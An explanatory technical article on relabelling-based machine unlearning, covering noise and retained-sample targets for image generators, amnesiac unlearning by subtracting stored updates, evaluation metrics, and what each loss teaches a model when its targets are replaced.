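# Relabelling-based unlearning for generative models: noise and retained-sample targets, forgetting and output quality

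## What relabelling-based unlearning is

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. In relabelling-based unlearning, a developer keeps training the model on the inputs it should forget but replaces their target outputs. The new target may be Gaussian noise or an unrelated image from the retained data. The idea came to generative models from classifiers, which Laura Graves and colleagues trained on deliberately wrong labels in 2021.

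The problem is easiest to see in image completion. Suppose a company has trained a model to fill in the missing parts of pictures, and the training images included a photographer's picture of her garden. When given only the border of that picture, the model restores the middle. The photographer wants her picture removed, but deleting the file from the company's server doesn't change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which the picture helped to set. *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a model as having "truly unlearned" an image when it can no longer faithfully reconstruct the original from part of it. *Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via ε-Constrained Optimization* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same test.

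Much of the motive for unlearning is legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read the article as applying to trained models as well as stored files, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still open to debate.

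### The two sets and the retrained model

The forget set contains the training examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains those on which the model should keep working as before. In the textbook definition, the two sets together make up the whole training set, but in experiments they often don't. Li and colleagues picked 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as the forget set and another 100 as the retain set, leaving 800 in neither.

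Unlearning is usually judged against a retrained model, which is trained from scratch without the forget set. Since the photographer's picture was not in its training data, nothing in its parameters can derive from that picture. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) state the ideal formally in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. If f is the unlearned model and g the retrained one, then f(x) ≈ g(x) should hold for every input x, including inputs unrelated to the forget set.

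The main reason not to simply retrain the model is the amount of computation it takes. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that training one large image model took 15.4 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU-v3 chips, and a bigger one took 34.5 hours. Both are small by the standards of current generative models. An unlearning run by Li and colleagues on a still smaller model of the same design took about an hour on a server with four graphics processors. The comparison is loose because the model sizes and hardware differ, but the gap is clear. Deletion requests also keep arriving. A company could collect them and retrain periodically, as Bogen and colleagues note, but it would still throw away all its earlier training each time.

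Because retraining is expensive, few studies of large generative models have a retrained model to compare against, even though that comparison defines successful unlearning. The main results of Li and colleagues don't include one.

### The loss

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. Relabelling uses a loss with two parts. Write f for the model, x for an image in the retain set, z for an image in the forget set, and T for the operation that removes part of an image. T(x) is then the condition, meaning the input that tells a generative model what to produce; in other models the condition is a class label or a text prompt. Write ℓ for whatever error measure the model normally trains on. The general form is:

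L = E[ ℓ(f(T(x)), x) ] + α · E[ ℓ(f(T(z)), y) ]

E is the average over the examples. The first term, the retain term, trains the model to keep producing the full image when given a cropped retain-set image. The second is the forget term. Ordinary training would use the forget-set image z as the target here, so the model would learn to restore it. Relabelling replaces z with y, which is either a fresh draw of Gaussian noise in the shape of an image (a noise target) or an image from the retain set (a retained-sample target). The forget weight α sets how much the forget term counts. At α = 0 the procedure is just further training on the retain set, and larger values push the model harder towards y.

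Training starts from the original model's parameters, so it takes less computation than retraining. At each step, Li and colleagues draw equal numbers of retain-set and forget-set images, compute both loss terms, and adjust the parameters to lower their sum. Five passes over the data were enough for two of their three models, and three passes were enough for the other.

Gradient ascent, the main alternative, keeps the original target z but subtracts the forget term, so training raises the original loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so the optimiser can keep lowering the total loss indefinitely by degrading the output further. A relabelled forget term, by contrast, has a minimum at which training can settle.

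### Three kinds of image model

Most of the direct evidence on relabelling comes from image-to-image models, which produce an image from another image. Three designs are common, each with its own version of ℓ. The systems that Li and colleagues tested date from 2021 and 2022.

A masked autoencoder, or MAE, cuts an image into square patches, hides most of them (typically 75%) and learns to predict the hidden ones. An encoder turns the visible patches into a compact internal representation, and a small decoder turns this back into pixels. The loss is the mean squared error between predicted and true pixels, which He and colleagues compute on the hidden patches only. They designed the system to learn useful representations rather than to produce high-quality pictures, and they discard the decoder after training. When several completions are possible, training with squared error pushes the prediction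 towards their average, which looks blurry.

VQ-GAN stands for vector-quantised generative adversarial network. In an adversarial network, a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. VQ-GAN uses this kind of training to build a vocabulary of image pieces called tokens, so that a 256 × 256 pixel image becomes a 16 × 16 grid of tokens. The unlearning papers use the name "VQ-GAN" for a larger system built on such a vocabulary, which *MAGE* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2022) introduced. In this system, a transformer network receives some of the tokens and predicts the hidden ones. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct token a low probability. Because the network learns probabilities over alternatives instead of averaging them, it can produce one sharp completion, and a different random seed gives a different one.

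A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the developer mixes a clean image x with Gaussian noise γ to get √η·x + √(1−η)·γ, where η sets the proportions. The network receives this mixture together with the condition T(x) and predicts γ, and the loss is the size of its error. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. This usually gives better results than adversarial networks but takes longer. Because a diffusion model already predicts noise, replacing the target with noise cannot mean quite what it means for an MAE. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the replacement goes into the input mixture.

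### Reading the scores

Three numbers dominate the results for image models. Each relies on a separate, previously trained network that converts images into features or class probabilities.

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares two sets of images. Inception-v3, an image classifier, converts every image into a list of features. The calculation then summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features and measures how far apart the summaries lie:

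FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Two sets with the same mean and covariance score 0, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. The inception score (IS) uses only the generated images. It is exp(E[KL(p(c|x) ‖ p(c))]), where p(c|x) is a classifier's probability for class c given image x, p(c) is the average of those probabilities over the whole set, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images fall into many classes. CLIP similarity is the cosine between the representations of two images in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and it shows how close the two images are in meaning. Some tables call it "CLIP embedding distance", which is misleading because a higher value means the images are closer.

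FID normally measures image quality, and *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes lower scores as meaning more realistic images. On the forget set, unlearning papers use FID to compare the model's completions with the real pictures, so a high score means that the model no longer restores what it should have forgotten. With a square of 128 × 128 pixels missing from the centre, the original diffusion model of Li and colleagues had an FID of 12.2 on the retain set and 14.6 on the forget set. Unlearning with their noise-based method raised the retain-set score only to 13.4 but the forget-set score to 107.9, as intended. On the forget set, IS also fell from 23.1 to 10.3 and CLIP similarity from 0.89 to 0.69.

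The inverted reading has weaknesses. FID measures how far images are from a reference set but not how they differ from it, so static, a grey smear and a crisp picture of the wrong thing can all score high. FID also depends on sample size. On the VQ-GAN model, the same method with the same forget weight has a retain-set FID of 15.0 in one table, computed on 5,000 test images, and 92.7 in another, computed on 500. FID estimates run high on small samples, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Scores from different papers therefore can't be safely compared unless the test sets match. Some newer work measures image quality and forgetting separately. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) uses FID only for quality on the retained classes and tests forgetting with independent classifiers.

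Li and colleagues unlearned with training images but tested on validation images, which the model had never seen but which come from the same classes. A high forget-set score on these images shows that the model has become bad at completing a whole category of pictures, which is broader than what the photographer asked for.

### Two goals under one name

Her request could mean that the model should behave as if it had never seen her picture, or that it should never produce her picture. Bogen and colleagues call the first goal removal and the second suppression, and they argue that treating them as interchangeable has confused researchers and policymakers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, also distinguishes methods intended for removal from those intended for suppression.

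The two goals have different mathematical forms, which Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, set side by side. Removal requires

Dis( Pr(unlearned model) ‖ Pr(retrained model) ) ≤ ε

where Dis is a distance between probability distributions over the parameters. Distributions come in because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data end with different parameters. Suppression needs no retrained model. It requires a function h(x, y), between 0 and 1, that scores whether output y to input x contains the unwanted content. The average of h must then stay below ε, even for the worst rephrasing or disguise of the input that the developer has decided to guard against.

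Removing the influence of training data from a model does not guarantee that the model will stop producing similar content. A model retrained without a certain phone number may still produce it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also point to CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse on request even though he appeared in its training data only in people's personal photographs. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) similarly notes that diffusion models can generate problematic images that were never in the training set. Conversely, a filter that blocks an output leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

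A model asked for something it has never seen can still produce coherent output. Cho and colleagues trained image generators without any pictures in the style of Van Gogh and then prompted them for that style. The models produced the wrong style, with much brown and blue and wavy backgrounds, but it was consistent across training runs with different random seeds. Masked autoencoders behave similarly. When they complete photographs from outside their training data, the result often differs from the original but still makes sense as a picture. A model retrained without the photographer's garden would most likely fill the gap with some other garden.

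Researchers disagree about which goal to adopt. Cho and colleagues still treat the retrained model as the gold standard. Feng and colleagues would abandon that standard for generative models, because a retrained model is rarely available and because closeness to it is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the content out of the output. The choice seems to depend on who requests the unlearning. A person who withdraws consent to the use of her data has a claim to its removal, while the owner of a cartoon character gains little from removal if the model can still draw the character.

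The formal definition that Li and colleagues use is closer to suppression. It requires outputs on the retain set to have the same distribution as the original model's and outputs on the forget set to have a very different one, and it does not refer to a retrained model. Static in place of the garden satisfies this definition very well, though Varshney and Torra (2025), in *Realistic Image-to-Image Machine Unlearning via Decoupling and Knowledge Retention*, object that a retrained model would not produce static. Static can also be of little practical use. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) gives the example of an artist who wants a generator to stop imitating an identifiable style. The provider in that case needs plausible pictures without the style, which a model that returned noise could not supply, even though it would have unlearned the artist.

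## Amnesiac machine learning: wrong labels and subtracted updates

Relabelling began with classifiers, which choose their output from a short list of labels, so a wrong label is easy to supply. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) proposed two ways to remove personal data from a trained classifier. The relabelling method, called "unlearning" in the paper, gives the sensitive examples random wrong labels and continues training. The other method, "amnesiac unlearning", stores the parameter updates during training and later subtracts those that involved sensitive examples.

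Later papers often confuse the two methods, probably because the paper's title refers to subtraction while the relabelling method has no distinctive name. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) lists "amnesiac relabeling" among the existing methods. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) describes subtraction correctly in its survey of methods, but its introduction mistakenly cites the same paper for "a form of gradient ascent". Subtraction and gradient ascent both move the parameters back up the slope of the loss, but gradient ascent computes a new gradient from the current model, whereas amnesiac unlearning reuses a stored update. Credit for random labels also varies, and Habbati and colleagues give it to another 2020 paper, by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto.

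### Training on wrong labels

To forget a whole class, Graves and colleagues replace the label of every example in it with a random incorrect one. To forget individual records, they replace each record in the training set with a few copies that have random wrong labels. They then train the network on the modified dataset for a few epochs (passes through the data). This dataset still contains the retained examples, so the procedure has both a forget term and a retain term. The number of relabelled copies acts as the forget weight. A company using this method must keep the sensitive data until training finishes, which Graves and colleagues consider acceptable because the General Data Protection Regulation allows up to a month for erasure.

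*Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning* (Li and Ghosh, 2023) assigns each deleted example every wrong label instead of one random label. With ten classes, the classifier trains on nine copies of each deleted example in a single batch, each copy with a different wrong label. Li and Ghosh tested this on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Test accuracy was 99.02% after 100 deletions but fell to 96.99% after 600, or 1% of the training set. A model retrained without those 600 images scored 99.14% on the test set and correctly classified 99% of the deleted images.

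A model that has never seen the deleted examples will still classify most of them correctly if they resemble the retained ones. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *AMUN*, retrained a model after removing a random 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The retrained model was right on 94.49% of the removed images and 94.33% of the test images. It differed from the original mainly in being less confident about the removed images. Training a model to get these images wrong therefore overshoots the goal of matching a retrained model. The wrong labels also conflict with what the model learns from similar retained images, which makes training unstable unless the developer uses a low learning rate and stops early.

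Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured the effect with a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether an example was in the training data. A score of 50 means the attack does no better than guessing between forgotten and unseen images. When training also included the retained examples, random labels brought the score to 51.33, but test accuracy fell to 92.17%. Without the retained examples, the score was 61.85, not far below the 64.17 the attack gets for images that are in a retrained model's training set. The model still classified every forgotten image correctly, so it had apparently changed very little. Their own method slightly alters the forgotten images so that the model misclassifies them, then trains the model on these copies with the wrong labels it gave them. With the retained examples available, this method brought the attack score to 50.18 and kept test accuracy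 at 93.45%.

Wrong labels work better for forgetting a whole class, because a model retrained without the class never learns to output its label. Zero accuracy on that class is then the correct result, although many different models can produce it.

### Subtracting stored updates

Amnesiac unlearning starts from the fact that a trained model's parameters are the initial parameters plus the sum of all the updates made during training. The developer records which examples were in each batch and stores the update that the batch produced. When a deletion request arrives, the new parameters are

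θ′ = θ − Σ Δ(s)

where θ stands for the trained parameters, Δ(s) is the stored update from batch s, and the sum runs over every batch that contained a sensitive example.

A model with one parameter can show how this works and where it goes wrong. Suppose θ starts at 0 and the loss on a batch is ½(θ − b)², where b is the value of θ that minimises the loss on that batch. The gradient is θ − b, so with a step size of 0.5 each batch moves θ halfway towards b. The model trains on three batches, with b equal to 2, then 10, then 4, and the second batch is sensitive.

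| Batch | Update in the original training | θ afterwards | Update without the sensitive batch | θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2 | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| b = 10 (sensitive) | +4.5 | 5.5 | none | 1 |
| b = 4 | −0.75 | 4.75 | +1.5 | 2.5 |

Training ends with θ at 4.75. Subtracting the sensitive update of 4.5 gives 0.25, but training without the sensitive batch would have given 2.5. The results differ because subtraction removes the sensitive update but not its effect on the last update. In the original training, the sensitive batch pushed θ above 4, so the last batch pulled it down. Without the sensitive batch, θ would have been below 4 and the last batch would have pushed it up.

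The last batch had also halved the effect of the sensitive one, so only 2.25 of the original 4.5 remained in θ, but subtraction removed the full 4.5. In this example, the error would grow with more batches. After ten more, less than 0.005 of the sensitive update would remain, and subtraction would still remove 4.5. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, their method does not reproduce retraining. Thudi and colleagues call the distance between the parameters of the unlearned and retrained models the verification error, which is 2.25 before the ten extra batches. They propose a training penalty that keeps the parameters from moving far, so that a later attempt to undo part of the training leaves a smaller error.

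The exact alternative is to repeat the later training. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that does this for language models. It returns to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the first affected step, then replays the remaining steps with the forgotten examples blanked out. In the example this gives 2.5, but it requires redoing everything after the checkpoint.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, propose an approximation that needs fewer resources. They take a checkpoint from before the model saw the unwanted data, train it briefly on that data, and subtract a multiple of the resulting change from the final model. In the example, training from θ = 1 on the sensitive batch produces a change of 4.5, and subtracting half of it gives exactly 2.5. For a real model, nobody knows the right multiple in advance, so the developer has to tune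 it. Rezaei and colleagues found the method competitive with other unlearning methods on language-model benchmarks. It remained effective with checkpoints saved hundreds of billions of tokens before the unwanted data, though closer ones worked better.

Unlike these later methods, amnesiac unlearning needs a log of individual updates. ResNet-18, the image classifier that Graves and colleagues used, has about 11 million parameters, so each update takes roughly 45 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. A log of ten epochs of 500 batches would take more than 200 gigabytes. A developer who knows which records might have to be deleted can store only the updates from batches containing those records. Graves and colleagues argue that even a full log usually costs less than retraining.

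Subtraction also removes what the model learned from the other examples in each affected batch. Graves and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to the original when they subtracted up to about 1% of the batches, but fell quickly beyond that. If a developer divides 50,000 images into batches of 100, each image affects one batch in 500, so five scattered images are usually enough to reach 1%. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that larger batches lead to greater losses on the retained data. Brief further training can restore the accuracy, but *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) describes the method as imperfect and "without guarantees".

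### What the original experiments measured

Graves and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their baseline, "naive retraining", removed the sensitive data from the training set and continued training the existing model. Despite its name, this baseline does not retrain the model from scratch, so the comparison shows whether the new methods forget faster than ordinary further training, but not how close they come to full retraining.

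On CIFAR-100, the baseline still classified about 40% of the target class correctly after ten epochs. Relabelling reduced this to nearly zero within two epochs, and subtraction did so immediately. Accuracy on the other classes stayed high with relabelling but fell at first with subtraction, which removed the updates from about 6% of the batches. A little further training restored it.

A membership inference attack on CIFAR-100 tested for leaks of individual records. The attack used 16 "shadow" models, trained on similar data, to learn how a model's predictions differ between examples it has and hasn't trained on. Recall, the share of the sensitive training examples that the attack correctly identified as training data, was 0.975 before deletion. One epoch of relabelling reduced it to 0, and subtraction did the same without any further training. The baseline reached 0.092 after one epoch,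 0.059 after two and 0 after three, so on this measure relabelling saved only two epochs.

Zero recall may also be the wrong goal. Thudi and colleagues point out that a membership attack may wrongly flag a record as training data even for a properly retrained model. A model on which the attack never flags a deleted record may therefore behave differently from a retrained one.

Graves and colleagues also ran a model inversion attack, which adjusts the pixels of a nearly blank image until the model assigns it to a chosen class. If the attack works, the image shows what the class looks like. They tried to recover the digit 3 from MNIST models. After ten epochs of the baseline, the digit was still somewhat recognisable, whereas relabelling made the attack useless almost immediately. Subtraction left dark, jumbled images that suggested the digit's shape until the model was trained further. This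 evidence is weaker than the recall figures, because they judged the images by eye after picking the most recognisable from several attempts.

"Amnesiac Machine Learning" says that accuracy and attacks can indicate whether a model is likely to leak private information, but "they are not methods of measuring how much information has been retained". A model that resists both attacks might still leak in some other way, and the researchers knew of no test that covered every kind of leak.

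### What random labels leave inside a classifier

In 2026 several groups tested directly for retained information. In a typical image classifier, many layers turn a picture into a list of features, and a final layer uses those features to score each class. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used random labels to make classifiers forget whole classes, and accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0% on CIFAR-10. They then froze the features and trained a new final layer on the full dataset, including correctly labelled examples of the forgotten class. This test, called a linear probe, shows whether the features still separate that class from the others.

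The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes, in per cent. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Classes forgotten | Original model | Retrained model | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 94.02 | 77.35 | 92.49 |
| CIFAR-10, three | 94.00 | 67.33 | 90.25 |
| CIFAR-100, one | 75.00 | 85.20 | 79.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ten | 75.90 | 60.94 | 72.08 |
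| Tiny-ImageNet, one | 60.80 | 46.40 | 58.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, twenty | 66.08 | 30.36 | 57.82 |

The retrained column is the most important comparison, because the features that a retrained model learned from other classes still help to recognise the forgotten one. A high probe score alone therefore does not prove that the data left a trace. In five of the six settings, random labels left the class easier to recover than retraining did, often by a wide margin. The exception is the single CIFAR-100 class, where the estimate is noisy because the test set has only 100 images of the class.

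Gao and colleagues trace the result to the final layer. In a well-trained classifier, the features of a class cluster around their average, and the final layer's weights for that class point towards that average. After training on random labels, the features still clustered, but the weights no longer pointed towards their average. To check that this change in the weights was enough to produce the result, they trained only the final layer on random labels, leaving the features unchanged. Accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to 0%, and accuracy on the other classes was slightly higher than when they trained the whole network.

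They then tried to rule out this easy solution by forcing the final-layer weights for each class to equal its average features. With random labels on one CIFAR-10 class, the probe's accuracy fell to 85.71%, still above the retrained model's, while the classifier's own accuracy on the forgotten class rose from 0% to 80.70%. Relabelling had depended heavily on the final layer, and it barely suppressed the class once that layer was constrained.

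Habbati and colleagues measured how the gradient from random labels is distributed across the layers of a ResNet-18. The later layers accounted for about 99% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100, which seems to explain in part why the earlier features survive. They then froze the last group of layers and the final layer, so that only earlier layers could change. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, but a linear probe recovered 96.8% of the class on CIFAR-10, against 91.8% for a retrained model. Since the class remained even when the updates were confined to earlier layers, the fault seems to lie in the objective, which only concerns the labels.

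The same study casts doubt on SalUn, a popular refinement of random labels that updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. Habbati and colleagues tried to recover a forgotten CIFAR-10 class by averaging the features of five examples and looking for images with similar features. They recovered 93.2% of the class after SalUn, 93.9% after updating the same number of randomly chosen weights, and 93.6% after updating every weight. They recovered 41.5% with a retrained model. On CIFAR-100 this test could not distinguish the methods from retraining, and the study covers only whole-class forgetting in one small architecture.

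Relabelling can also damage features that the model should keep. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) made a small vision transformer forget 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Random labels reduced accuracy on those classes to 0.4%, close to the retrained model's 0%. They then froze the features and trained a new final layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The retrained model's features gave 90.29% accuracy and the original model's 89.71%, but the relabelled model's gave only 75.46%, the lowest of the eight unlearning methods they tested. By their measure, the relabelled model also lacked more of the retrained model's features than any of the other unlearned models did.

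They prove in a simplified model that longer relabelling need not solve this. Each input contains a shortcut that always predicts the correct label, plus a pattern that predicts the correct label in the retain set and the wrong one in the forget set. They scale the pattern so that its effects cancel over the full dataset, and the original model learns only the shortcut. Once the forget set is deleted, the pattern becomes reliable, and a retrained model relies on it almost entirely. Under random labels, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the pattern's instead approaches (1 − ε)/(2ε), where ε is the forget set's share of the data. For a forget set of 1%, this limit is 49.5. Training on the retain set at the same time does not change the limit. The setting is artificial, but it shows that a retrained model can have features the original never learned, so unlearning may require adding new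 features as well as removing old ones.

### From a list of labels to an image

Subtracting updates requires no replacement target, so in principle it works on an image generator unchanged. It would be well suited to removing the photographer's single picture, provided the company had logged the updates from the start. Relabelling is harder to apply to image generators because there is no finite list of wrong answers to choose from.

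A CIFAR-10 classifier has nine wrong labels for each picture, all of which it already uses as outputs, so Li and Ghosh can train on every one. A 256 × 256 colour image, by contrast, consists of 196,608 numbers, and almost every combination of values differs from the original photograph. If the developer changed one pixel of the original and used the result as the target, it would technically be wrong, but the model would still learn to restore the photograph. Choosing every pixel at random would almost always produce static. The developer therefore has to decide what kind of wrong image to use. Gaussian noise is easy to generate but doesn't form a picture, while images from the retain set rarely fit the border around the missing part.

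The loss also changes because an image, unlike a label, can be wrong by a little or a lot, and squared error penalises it accordingly. An image generator has no separate set of weights for the photographer's garden that training could redirect, so the final-layer explanation for classifiers doesn't transfer directly. When the target may differ each time the same border appears, what the generator learns depends on its loss.

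## What a model learns when its target is replaced

The model can't predict the replacement target from the border of the photographer's garden, so it can't match every target it might be given. Training pushes it towards the output with the lowest average loss across those targets.

A short theoretical calculation gives the output that minimizes each kind of loss. The calculations assume that the network is flexible enough to fit its output for each input separately, and that training continues until the loss stops falling.

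### Squared error teaches the average

Take a single pixel in the gap, on a scale where 0 is the average colour of the dataset. Suppose four draws of noise give it the targets 0.8, −1.3, 0.2 and 0.3. If the model outputs 0, the squared errors are 0.64, 1.69, 0.04 and 0.09, and their average is 0.615. If it outputs 0.5, the average rises to 0.865. No output does better than 0, which is the mean of the four targets. For any output c and random target y,

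E[(c − y)²] = Var(y) + (c − E[y])²

The model cannot reduce the variance of the targets, which is 0.615 in this example. It can only remove the rest of the error, by outputting the mean. The same holds for every pixel, so the image with the lowest expected error is the pixel-by-pixel mean of the targets.

Gaussian noise has a mean of 0 at every pixel, and Li and colleagues normalise their images so that 0 is the average colour. The completion with the lowest expected squared error is therefore a flat, greyish patch, so noise targets don't teach a masked autoencoder to produce noise. If the model produced its own noise, its expected squared error would be 2 per pixel, against 1 for grey, because its randomness would add to the randomness of the target.

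When the targets are retained images, the model also learns their average. If a pixel is 0.9 in half of them and −0.7 in the other half, the best output is 0.1, a value found in neither half. Across the whole gap, the model learns a blurred blend in which details cancel out and only common features remain, such as a lighter upper half if many of the images include sky.

Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018), in *Noise2Noise*, used the same principle for the opposite purpose, to restore pictures. They trained networks to clean up noisy photographs, but used second noisy copies as targets instead of clean ones. The noise had a mean of zero, so the best output was still the clean photograph. On a standard measure of image fidelity, networks trained on clean targets scored 31.63 decibels and those trained on noisy targets scored 31.61. The training loss did not fall, because no network could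 predict the noise in its targets, yet the results improved just as quickly. A noise target in unlearning has the same kind of noise but no photograph beneath it, so its mean is blank.

Lehtinen and colleagues also tried targets in which random colours replaced some of the pixels. With squared error, the output shifted strongly towards grey, because the mean included both the right colour and the random ones. Relabelling creates a similar mixture if the retain set contains a near-duplicate of the garden picture. The retain term's target is the picture x, while the forget term, with weight α, has targets that average 0. If the two inputs are indistinguishable and equally frequent, the best shared output is x/(1 + α). At α = 0.25, the value Li and colleagues use, this output is the garden picture at 80% of its original contrast.

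When each input has only one kind of target, the forget weight doesn't change the optimum. It still matters in practice because all inputs share the same parameters, so a change made for one picture affects others.

### When the norm is not squared

Li and colleagues' formulas for the masked autoencoder leave the error unsquared, although their text, like that of He and colleagues, describes the model's usual loss as mean squared error. Without the square, the best output is a median of the targets instead of their mean. Any output from 0.2 to 0.3 then gives the lowest average error for the single pixel with four noise targets, as does any output from −0.7 to 0.9 for the two retained values.

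For a whole image, the unsquared loss is the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. The image with the smallest average distance to the targets is their geometric median. Gaussian noise is symmetric around 0, so its geometric median is flat grey, the same result as under squared error. Retained images still usually produce a blend, but each one counts in inverse proportion to its distance from the result, so unusual pictures have less influence. If a single image supplies more than half of the targets, the geometric median is exactly that image, whereas under squared error it would only be the strongest part of the blend.

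### Cross-entropy teaches the frequencies

A model trained with cross-entropy outputs a probability for each option, and its average loss is lowest when those probabilities match how often each option is the target. If a classifier's labels are uniformly random over ten classes, it does best by giving each class a probability of 0.1, for an average loss of log 10, or about 2.30. If it gives one class 0.5 and divides the rest equally, the loss rises to 2.67.

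If the developer instead drew only from the wrong labels, as Graves and colleagues do, the optimum with fresh draws would be a probability of 1/9 for each wrong class and 0 for the right one. A model that reached this optimum would never predict the right class, but anyone who could read its probabilities could identify it as the only class with probability zero. Drawing from all ten labels avoids this leak, although a flat prediction for a clear photograph would still look suspicious.

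The same rule applies to the image tokens in *MAGE*, which the unlearning papers call VQ-GAN. With retained-sample targets, the probability of a token at each position becomes its frequency there among the retained images. Sampling then picks one of these tokens, so each piece of the image is sharp.

However, the pieces may not fit together. If the model filled every position at once, one token could come from a beach and its neighbour from a kitchen. MAGE instead fills in an image over 20 steps, keeping the more probable tokens first and using them to predict the rest. This could produce a coherent picture, but only if relabelled training also includes partly filled gaps. With noise targets, the model would learn the frequencies of the tokens that represent static.

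### Diffusion models can produce real noise

A diffusion model usually trains with squared error as well, but it arrives at neither a grey patch nor a blend. Write u for the mixture of image and noise from which it predicts the noise γ:

u = √η·x + √(1−η)·γ

*Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best prediction is again a mean, but only over the values of γ consistent with u. Since u contains traces of the replacement image, the model has much more information than a masked autoencoder, which receives only the border.

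Suppose the developer replaces the image x with standard Gaussian noise. Each pixel of x and of γ then has mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the other. The mixture u has variance η + (1−η) = 1, and its covariance with γ is √(1−η). For Gaussian variables with mean 0, the conditional mean is the covariance divided by the variance of u, multiplied by u:

E[γ | u] = √(1−η)·u

If η is 0.36 and a pixel of u is 1.5, the best guess for γ is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The best guess for x is then 0.9, and combining the two guesses gives back the pixel's value, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.5. The same result follows from a more general theorem for Gaussian data that *Designing Scheduling for Diffusion Models via Spectral Analysis* (Benita, Elad and Keshet, 2025) uses to study how diffusion models generate their output.

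To see what such a model generates, take a deterministic sampler. At each step it estimates x and γ from the current mixture, then recombines them with slightly less noise, raising η to η′. With the prediction above, this multiplies every pixel by

√(η·η′) + √((1−η)·(1−η′))

which is just under 1 when the step is small. The sampler therefore returns the random noise it started from, slightly weakened. With 50 steps, the output can keep about 98% of the original amplitude. A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step also ends with Gaussian noise, as Benita and colleagues show for Gaussian data in general. So a diffusion model trained to its optimum on noise images fills the garden's border with real static.

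This depends on replacing x alone. The formula Li and colleagues print for their noise baseline appears to replace the whole mixture. If it does, the input contains no information about γ and the best prediction is 0.

With retained images as x, the best estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the retained images x₁, x₂ and so on. The weight of image xᵢ is proportional to

exp( −‖u − √η·xᵢ‖² / (2(1−η)) )

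so the images most likely to have produced u count most. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the same kind of average over a finite set of samples.

The single pixel with retained values 0.9 and −0.7 shows how the estimate changes as the noise falls. Suppose u is 0.5. Early in sampling, when η is 0.01, either value could easily have produced it, and the estimate is 0.13, close to the plain average of 0.1. Near the end, when η is 0.96, the value 0.9 is millions of times more likely than −0.7, and the estimate is 0.90. In a full image, sampling likewise begins with a blend but settles on one retained picture, even though the model averages at every step. Different starting noise can lead to a different picture.

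A model exactly at this optimum would reproduce images from the retain set, which could expose other people's photographs in place of the photographer's. Xu and colleagues caution that a model that reached its optimal loss might be overfitting. A model that generalises should instead generate new images resembling the retained ones.

The choice of norm affects how varied those pictures are. *Palette* (2021), which introduced the diffusion model that Li and colleagues later used for unlearning, found that squared error gave more varied samples than absolute error when the model filled in or coloured images. A model given retained-sample targets might therefore return to a narrower range of pictures if it is trained with absolute error.

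### With an adversarial loss, the discriminator decides

Under an adversarial loss, whether an output counts as a match depends on which differences the discriminator can detect, so the definition of error is not fixed. The generator has reached its optimum when the discriminator can distinguish its outputs from target images no better than chance.

*Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) compared discriminators that saw the generator's input with ones that didn't. If the discriminator sees the border, it can learn that the garden's border is paired with static or with retained images, depending on the target. The best generator then produces outputs with the same distribution as the replacements. A grey patch or a blurred blend would fail, because the discriminator could easily distinguish it from the targets.

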